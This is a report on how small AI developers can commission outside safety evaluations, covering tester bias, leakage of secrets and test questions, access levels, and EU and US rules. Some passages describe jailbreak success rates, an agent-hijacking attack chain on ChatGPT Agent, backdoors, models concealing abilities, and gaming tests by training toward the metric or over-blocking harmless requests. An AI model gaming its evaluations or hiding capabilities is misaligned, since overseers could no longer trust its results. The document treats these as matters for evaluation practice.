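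A grader built for general chatbots might mark any detailed answer about a toxic reagent as a failure. This would barely lower a general chatbot's score, but it would ruin the score of the chemistry company's tool for chemists. The company would then have to choose between a poor grade and a worse product, as the founder feared.

It's harder to say how far the customer should trust such a benchmark. Large members benefit from a test that their own models pass, but they also compete, so each has a reason to object to a rule that favours a rival. If they all do badly on a hazard, though, they may all prefer to leave it out, and their rivalry won't prevent that. A small member will probably gain more by pressing for the test to cover one missing hazard, and for a published explanation of the grade boundaries, than by contributing more questions. It can also publish its own product test beside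 the official grade and explain why the two differ.

### An evaluation that the developer never asked for

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, somebody else may choose the tests, set the pass marks and control the results, leaving the developer only the release decision it has already made. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has tested Chinese open-weight models on the government's initiative. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the September 2025 evaluation, which followed a presidential plan directing CAISI to study leading Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference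 models.

CAISI also tested for risks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have chosen itself. It counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's models as in the American ones. In a later test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Customers may well want to know this, but an evaluator that the developer does not pay can still have interests of its own. When announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that they showed American AI dominating and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

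DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, provides the best evidence for the customer's argument. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. DeepSeek could not have reported results from a test it had no access to, so the gap doesn't prove that it chose its benchmarks dishonestly. These tests measured ability, not safety, but they show how much the choice of test can affect how capable a model appears.

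CAISI took several precautions that make the result of its DeepSeek evaluation easier to believe despite the politics. It committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it had set the model up correctly. Buck counts the evaluation among those whose conclusions do not rest on undisclosed facts, which seems slightly generous because outsiders cannot inspect the private test questions.

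An evaluator without the developer's help may also have to run a less thorough test. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 at least four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. Moonshot could still have used these findings before it released the weights.

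DeepSeek and Moonshot are much bigger than most start-ups, and a state institute is unlikely to spend time on a weak model. Private testers can do the same work once they have the weights. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), describes three test suites that the company ran on a self-hosted copy. A small open-weight developer can prepare for outside testing with little effort by publishing its recommended settings and its scores on a few public tests. An outside tester can then detect a faulty setup, and the developer can point to a faulty setup if it disputes the result.

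Uninvited evaluators also have to decide how to treat missing information. Buck describes the choice between giving a developer a low mark for what it hasn't disclosed and making a best guess. A low mark encourages disclosure but may be wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. A small developer that publishes almost nothing could get a low mark for the same reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would make uninvited testing less risky for them.

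### How payment bends findings

A client can influence a paid tester without asking for anything improper. The tester has to decide how many attacks to try, when to stop, whether an ambiguous answer counts as dangerous, and how prominently to report it. If the tester wants another contract, it has a reason to decide doubtful points in the client's favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Clients can produce the same bias simply by hiring testers with a reputation for leniency.

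Better evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where the law required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They changed the audit terms for 233 plants and left the other 240 under the old system.

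The researchers made four changes for the treatment group:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the other group reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than honest measurement would have cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
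- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The four changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new terms than under the old ones. Plants in the treatment group also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

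### How far Gujarat carries over

The plants in the trial were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of reported capital. They are closer in size to a small AI developer than the AI companies that most of the evidence covers. The trial also suggests that commercial pressure can affect a tester's findings even when each client provides little of its income. No single plant in Gujarat can have mattered much to an auditor with many clients, but a reputation for leniency could still win business from all of them.

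Other differences make the result harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and standard instruments for measuring it, whereas AI testers lack agreed methods, so two honest teams can disagree about the same model. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, while most small AI developers can skip testing if they dislike the tester. Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, and some auditors had apparently not taken all the required measurements. AI evaluators who publish their methods are probably less biased.

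Test results should be easier to recheck for AI than for pollution. Emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model, and a second team can rerun the same questions or regrade the same answers.

The trial also cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee without checks leaves room for side payments, and checks alone do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the audit. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

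### Remedies for small clients

Ten start-ups could copy most of the Gujarat package without a law. Each would pay a flat fee to an administrator, who would pick a tester at random from those qualified for the relevant risk. The administrator could also have a second specialist spend two days rechecking one evaluation in five, which would add $400 to $600 to the average cost of an evaluation at Bowley's rates. Random selection would help little with biological weapons, where only one qualified tester may be available. The start-ups would also need to commit for a year or two, because otherwise a company that drew a strict tester could leave.

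Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors, so that none stays with one company indefinitely, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. They point to ties other than fees, such as shares in the developer or hopes of a job there. A small developer can ask its assessor about both by email.

Some evaluators refuse payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and requested one of the seven questions, and the two organizations agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty excerpts of the agents' raw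 reasoning.

METR writes that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee removed one source of pressure on METR, but it still needed access. A small developer's tester would probably want to be paid, but it would feel much less pressure over access, because few testers depend on access to a small company's models.

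The cheapest remedy for a small client is to give evaluators a fixed right to publish. OpenAI's contracts generally let it veto publication, but one excerpt it has released frees researchers from confidentiality for non-commercial publications based on the public version of a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. METR's report opens with such a statement.

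Charnock and colleagues write about assessors who work inside the largest companies, but a two-week contract can use the same terms. It could allow the tester to publish 30 days after delivering the report, and let the client remove only trade secrets, personal data and instructions that would help an attacker. The two sides have to agree on this before the first test, because a client that has already seen a bad result has a strong reason to refuse.

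### Who should pay

The largest companies and the evaluators still disagree about funding. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded testers, citing the urgency of the work. It said in a blog post that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. METR and other non-profits plan to use their own funds for trial work at Anthropic. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license evaluators because he expects those that depend on AI companies for revenue to start approving whatever they see.

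Each source of funding has a drawback. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR, so an unfavourable evaluation could lose it other business as well as the testing contract. Donations avoid that conflict, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of the visible outside testing. If one of them loses interest in a risk, several evaluators may stop testing for it at once. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has favoured more federal support for independent auditing and for training auditors. Public money would help small developers the most, since they can least afford a tester, but the DeepSeek announcement shows that a government can also have a stake in the result.

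A start-up can do little to settle this dispute, because the companies involved are so large. If it pays its own tester, it can at least have the report state who chose the tester, the fee, any other business between the two, and which passages the start-up asked to remove.

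## What knowledge leaks, and to whom

The passages that a start-up asks a tester to remove from a report usually contain something it does not want a competitor or an attacker to read. By then, the tester has already read them. Knowledge leakage is the unwanted passing of a developer's or an evaluator's private information to someone who can use it, and testing can cause it in four ways:

- The developer's secrets reach the evaluator.
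- The evaluator carries them to its other clients, some of which may be the developer's rivals.
- The evaluator's private test questions reach the developer, which could train its model on them.
- A finding about how to misuse the model reaches the public before anyone has fixed the fault.

In-house testing avoids most of these risks because no outsider sees the model or supplies the questions. Outsourcing creates all four, and pooling can put a developer's information within reach of its direct competitors.

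Most research on these leaks concerns the largest companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, maps the security risks of outside testing, but only for closed frontier models. It leaves out open-weight and specialised models, which many smaller developers make, so its findings apply to smaller developers only by extension.

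### What a developer has to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what the owner of a closed model may want to keep from an evaluator: the weights, the architecture, the training methods and data, the exact version under test, and details of the safeguards. Weights are valuable because the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

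The twelve-person company that retrained an open-weight model on chemistry papers has different secrets to protect, mainly its choice of papers and its training method, since anyone can download the original model. Some of the papers may contain a customer's unpublished results, which is a good reason for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues mention that an owner may also hide its training data for a worse reason, to avoid copyright claims.

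Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Asking the model questions was among the least dangerous, but still carried a medium risk of theft because someone can train a copy on the answers. They rated access to training data as a high risk because it helps a rival reconstruct what the model can do. The chemistry company might therefore lose more by handing over its list of papers than by letting a tester question the model for two weeks.

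The known leaks are often accidents. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone, and it contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. Neither case involved a hired safety evaluator, and there is little evidence that evaluators leak their clients' secrets. That may partly reflect underreporting, since Hurel and colleagues warn that companies disclose few incidents of any kind.

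An open-weight developer has much less to hide after release than before it. Before release, a leak could give competitors an early look at the model and take away the developer's chance to withhold it if the tests go badly. After release, anyone can inspect the weights and retrain the model. A tester can also run it on its own computers, as the security company Irregular did with Kimi K3, so the developer never sees the test questions. The training data, the training method and the next model can still remain secret. Such a developer needs its tightest security in the weeks before release, which is also when outside testing is most useful.

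### When both sides have a secret

Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to define the conflict between an evaluator's need for information and a developer's wish to keep it private. They write I(M) for everything the model's owner (M) knows and I(E) for everything the evaluator (E) knows. The two sets may overlap.

Each side has a private set, P(M) or P(E), which is the part of its knowledge that it wants to keep from the other. Each side also has a required set. R(E) is what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner, and R(M) is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either of these conditions holds:

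- P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide.
- P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅, meaning that the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

If both conditions hold, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes models, datasets and assurances, such as proof that a tester has followed the agreed rules.

Suppose the chemistry company has one secret, the list of papers it used for training, which we can call t. The tester also has one, a set of 40 hidden questions about toxic reagents, called q. Both know the version number of the model, v. Then:

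- I(M) = {t, v} and P(M) = {t}
- I(E) = {q, v} and P(E) = {q}

The tester needs t, because a correct answer means less if the model has memorised it from one of the papers. The company wants to check that the tester kept to the agreed subject and did not use the sessions to copy the model, which requires a log of the sessions, and that log contains q. So R(E) = {t} and R(M) = {q}, and each side can get what it needs only if the other reveals its secret.

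Bucknall and colleagues suggest one solution, a neutral intermediary who can see everything. For example, a university chemist could read both lists and the log, and report that the papers contain the answers to 12 of the 40 questions and that the tester stayed on the subject. The tester could then discount those 12 questions without seeing the list of papers. Both sides have to trust the chemist, and the company has to give up some control over the test. For a small test, this might take the chemist a day.

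Bucknall and colleagues think that current practice protects owners much better than evaluators. Testing is voluntary, so a large company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the testing. A small developer that needs a scarce specialist has less bargaining power, and the specialist may be able to insist on keeping the test questions private.

### How much the evaluator gets to see

A developer can limit leaks by showing the evaluator less, but this makes the test less rigorous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels so that developers and evaluators can describe this trade-off in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

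| Level | What it reveals to the evaluator | What the evaluator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals; its standing instructions and tools; the sensitive subjects in its training data; how well its safeguards perform | Any chance to find dangers before release. Tests of the public product may also mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability |
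| AL2, grey-box | The probabilities behind each word; the responses of the safety filters; results from retraining the model on the evaluator's own data; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Precise estimates from few samples, and abilities that only appear after retraining |
| AL3, white-box | The model's internal calculations; a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | The best chance of finding hidden behaviour, or an ability that the model is concealing |

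The word probabilities in AL2 help evaluators find rare answers, but evaluators can also use them to work out details of the model's architecture. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities will see it listed at 0.1% after asking once.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They recommend at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3. More information does not make up for a short test, since the evaluator has no time to read it. It also does not replace access to the model. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by asking questions, even for someone who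 has the full training data.

The levels are meant for frontier companies, and a small developer would find some parts much easier than others. Handing over the weights gives the evaluator nearly all the model access in AL2 and AL3 at once. The written information takes more work, and a start-up that kept no record of its training data cannot provide a breakdown of it.

The largest companies now give outside evaluators more access than in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues found no case of such evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire analyse the internals of its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four outside assessors can also get source code, training data and internal test results, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent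 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to CNBC, Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

### What employees tell evaluators

Evaluators also learn from talking to a developer's staff, and those conversations are harder to control than access to a model. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. Korbak had been the technical contact for the team from METR and Redwood Research that investigated the Hugging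 Face break-in.

OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies. They also said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claims the three broke its policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

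Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages it meant and put nothing in writing. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that this access was left over from earlier work.

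OpenAI fired three safety researchers over an alleged leak of confidential data. In a joint letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the initial reports did not identify the information or the organisation that allegedly received it.

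In OpenAI's account, its employees passed on information despite clear rules, while in the former employees' account, the company punished conduct its own leaders knew about. Before the evaluator arrives, a small developer can reduce both risks by writing down what staff may discuss and who can approve exceptions. Writing this down might take an afternoon at a company of twelve. Whoever approves an exception should do so by email so that nobody has to rely on memory later.

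Unclear rules can also make a test less useful. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An evaluator may never hear about a fault if the employees who know of it are afraid to speak, and at small developers, often only one or two people understand a given part of the model.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo includes a rule that smaller developers could copy. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This lets employees speak more freely, since a casual remark cannot go straight into a public report, but a true and important statement may remain unpublished.

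### From one client to another

Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with several clients could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up without writing it down. A specialist might notice that the chemistry company stopped its model from refusing harmless requests by adding a certain kind of training example. Six months later, they might suggest the same fix to a rival without remembering where the idea came from. A confidentiality agreement can stop the specialist from passing on documents, but it can't prevent this kind of accidental leak.

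Outside specialists are more likely to carry knowledge between rival developers in fields with few specialists, because the rivals may have to hire the same people. The same can happen when developers in a pool share a virologist. Two start-ups that test each other's unreleased models learn from each other directly.

A developer's information is at greater risk if a rival buys its evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a supplier that other developers might use to study their models. A buyer could gain access to test results, transcripts and perhaps unreleased weights, depending on the evaluator's contracts. Even a minority stake might give a rival influence or information. An evaluator that tests many developers' models, as Scale AI planned to do for the US institute, would hold information about all of them.

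A small client can't stop its evaluator from being sold, but its contract can require the evaluator to give notice of any change in ownership. The client should then be able to end the contract and have the evaluator delete the client's files before a new owner gets access to them. These terms are easiest to get before signing, when the evaluator still wants the business. They should also cover hosted testing software, because the client's prompts and results pass through the supplier's servers. A developer that runs free software such as Inspect on its own computers doesn't have this problem.

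### Why test questions have to stay hidden

Test contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the score no longer measures what it should. Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a test without having seen them before. If it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, its expected score rises to 65%, because it gets all of the memorised questions right and half of the rest.

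The effect of contamination depends on the kind of test. On a test of dangerous abilities, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may delay a safe release. On a safeguard test, a model that has learned to refuse the exact test prompts may look safe but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. The second error is worse for the public, and neither the developer nor its customers have much reason to look for it.

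Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge collections of internet text that may include published tests. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. A public web page had collected some similar drawings of animals, and the feat is less impressive if the training data included many of this kind. A developer that adapts another company's model inherits this uncertainty and usually can't inspect the original training data.

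Private questions can leak during the test itself, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers could record every question. Some companies offer not to retain this data, and OpenAI has agreed to this for some outside testers, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify the promise. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on "semi-private" questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

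Knowing how a test works can also spoil it, even if the questions stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. A developer can also spoil a test less deliberately, by training a model towards whatever the evaluator measures. If a safety filter's score depends only on how many harmful requests it catches, a developer can raise the score by making the filter block more harmless ones.

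Keeping questions hidden matters even more for pooled tests than for private ones, because one leak can spoil the test for every member. If ten developers can see a pool's questions and each has a 5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. MLCommons reduces this risk by keeping AILuminate's official prompts hidden.

If the questions are secret, members can't check whether they are fair. The chemistry company couldn't tell if a pool's test marked ordinary laboratory advice as dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators privately, which would give some assurance without exposing the questions. A small pool could instead replace a fifth of its questions each year and publish the old ones, so members can see what the test was like. Replacing questions costs money, but the pool would eventually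 have to do it anyway as models improve.

### Findings that could help an attacker

A successful safety test may produce working instructions for an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

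CAISI's testers initially thought that OpenAI's other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If they had published the flaws as harmless, someone else might have found the same combination. The episode is a good argument for telling the developer first, even when a finding looks minor.

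Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. They also recommend an agreed process for disclosure and legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith. A small developer can include all of this in its contract, but it also needs somebody to read the reports. If its only security engineer is on holiday, an urgent report may go unanswered for a week.

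Open-weight developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak may keep working on those copies for as long as anyone uses them. The evaluator can still publish how often an attack succeeds and leave out the prompts. Readers then learn about the risk but have to trust the evaluator's figures.

A developer may also call an embarrassing result hazardous to keep it out of a report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. A small client's contract could also let a specialist whom both sides accept decide any disputed passage.

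### What the developer's staff don't learn

Outsourcing can also leave a developer knowing less about testing than if it had done the work itself. An outside tester might spend two weeks finding out which prompts bring out a model's chemistry knowledge, which tools help the model and which scores are misleading. If the developer receives only a report, most of that skill stays with the tester, and the developer depends on the tester even more.

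The evaluator can also find less if the two sides share little information. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflections on an early audit by METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of this help without seeing the evaluators' methods, by providing more access and information. They accept that evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

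That may suit a large company with its own testing team, but a small developer has more to learn from watching the tester work. One of its engineers could work beside the tester on practice questions, then leave while the tester runs the hidden ones. The engineer would learn how to elicit abilities and judge answers without seeing the hidden questions during the test. Afterwards, the tester could go through 20 of the 200 hidden questions with the engineer and replace those 20 before the next release.

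Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate an outside evaluation. At a small company, an engineer who works on the model would be a better choice than whoever is least busy, because the person who answers the tester's questions also learns how to test.

### What a small firm can afford

The published work on protections gives almost no prices, so the costs below are rough judgements for a company of about twelve people.

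| Protection | Main cost to a small firm | What it does not prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A few hours of legal work | Careless leaks, or the use of remembered know-how | In use |
| Staff separation | Less choice of staff and testers | Informal conversations | Common in other industries; recommended for AI |
| On-site testing | Travel, a prepared computer and staff time | The developer seeing the test questions | In use at OpenAI |
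| Secure computing environments | From a few hours for restricted accounts to months of engineering for sealed hardware | Depends on the design | Restricted access in use; sealed hardware at the demonstration stage |
| Cryptographic methods | Specialist staff and much extra computing | In current designs, the developer seeing the test | Research only |

Contracts are a good starting point because they are cheap and cover all four kinds of leak. But they work mainly through the threat of a lawsuit. A start-up may not be able to afford to sue, and if it did, it would have to prove that a rival's idea came from the evaluator. A contract probably gives more protection if the evaluator depends on its reputation than if it is an unknown firm.

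Staff separation means keeping people who know a secret away from work where they could use it. An evaluator can assign different specialists to rival clients, and a developer can keep the people who handle test logs away from training. Large firms can do this easily. In a company of twelve, the same engineer may have to do both jobs, and an evaluator with only one chemist cannot assign different chemists to rival clients. A developer can more realistically ask that the specialist not work for a direct competitor for six months, although the evaluator may charge for the lost business.

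On-site testing keeps the weights and documents in the developer's building, but it tends to limit the evaluator's time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones, and had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. Few small developers will have as much material as OpenAI, so two weeks on site may be enough. The evaluator's questions will still pass through the developer's computers.

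With ordinary computers, whoever operates the machine can usually see both the model and the questions. If the evaluator runs the test, it can copy the weights, and if the developer runs it, it can record the questions. Renting a machine that a neutral person controls avoids this but requires trust in that person. The cheapest technical improvement is to limit what each account can do. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys and records of every session. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls. This is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google, but most of these basic measures take an engineer only a few hours.

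A secure enclave could remove the need for a trusted operator. It is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents. In principle, the developer could load the model, the evaluator could load the questions, and only the score would come out. In 2024, a team demonstrated this for a simple benchmark, but the evaluator could see the model's architecture and everyone had to be online at the same time. A developer of a small open-weight model might accept revealing the architecture, since it will soon be public anyway, but would still have to pay for the engineering.

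Cryptographic methods are further from everyday use. A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a published score came from the model its customers use, without revealing the weights. The designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed don't protect hidden questions, because they assume that the developer can see the whole test. The researchers knew of no existing work on proving that a developer had not recorded an evaluator's questions. Charnock and colleagues wrote in 2026 that privacy tools of this kind still had to become more efficient on large models.

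A much simpler cryptographic tool, the hash, is already free. The developer and the evaluator can each compute a hash of the model file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator can print it in its report without revealing anything useful about the model. If the developer later publishes the weights, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the released model is the one the evaluator tested. Customers of a closed model can't do this, but the evaluator could return after release and check the file on the developer's servers.

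## What the law requires of smaller developers

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require most smaller developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Other rules may apply to their products, for example if they sell medical devices. Otherwise they can test in-house, outsource the testing, pool it with other developers or skip it. They lose some of this freedom if a model passes a computing threshold, and the EU's threshold applies to companies of any size.

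### Who falls under which law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of the developer's staff or revenue. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society from the most capable models. The European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

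The American computing thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fuller duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two figures. A smaller company above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to hire outside testers, although California's large developers must explain how they use them.

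A start-up can afford to train a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If one processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes about 7 million processor-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The Apertus project had more computing time than that. A company of thirty people with one good funding round could therefore be subject to the heaviest EU duties for its model but have no duties under SB 53 or RAISE.

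These duties rarely apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, an adapter generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion words takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, tens of thousands of times less than the EU threshold. The twelve-person chemistry company would not have to provide any evaluation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

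EU law does not require the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model to test it for safety, but it does impose other duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. An open licence can remove some of the documentation duties, but not for a model with systemic risk.

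### What the EU Code asks for

A developer with a systemic-risk model can show that it meets the Act by signing and following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 organisations that have signed the whole Code, from Google and OpenAI to small firms such as Pleias. The safety chapter applies only to the few signatories with systemic-risk models, so most small signatories have no testing duties under it.

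*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires those few developers to have their own staff evaluate a model before release for at least four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for these risks before release, unless one of two exceptions applies.

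The Act itself requires adversarial testing, but its preamble allows this to be internal or external, as appropriate. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), however, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. A small developer that refused to sign the Code could argue that internal tests alone are enough, but this would contradict the regulator's public position.

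The Code gives the same examples of suitable experience for testers as METR's template. External evaluators also need adequate information security and must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer can still pay them a fee, but a tester that earned most of its income from one client would struggle to meet the definition. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report from an AI Office workshop on these questions.

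Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. At Bowley's rates for security testers, hiring a team of two specialists for each of the four risks for four weeks would cost $160,000 to $243,000 in total. That is less than 2% of a $14 million training bill, so a start-up may find it harder to recruit four qualified teams than to pay them.

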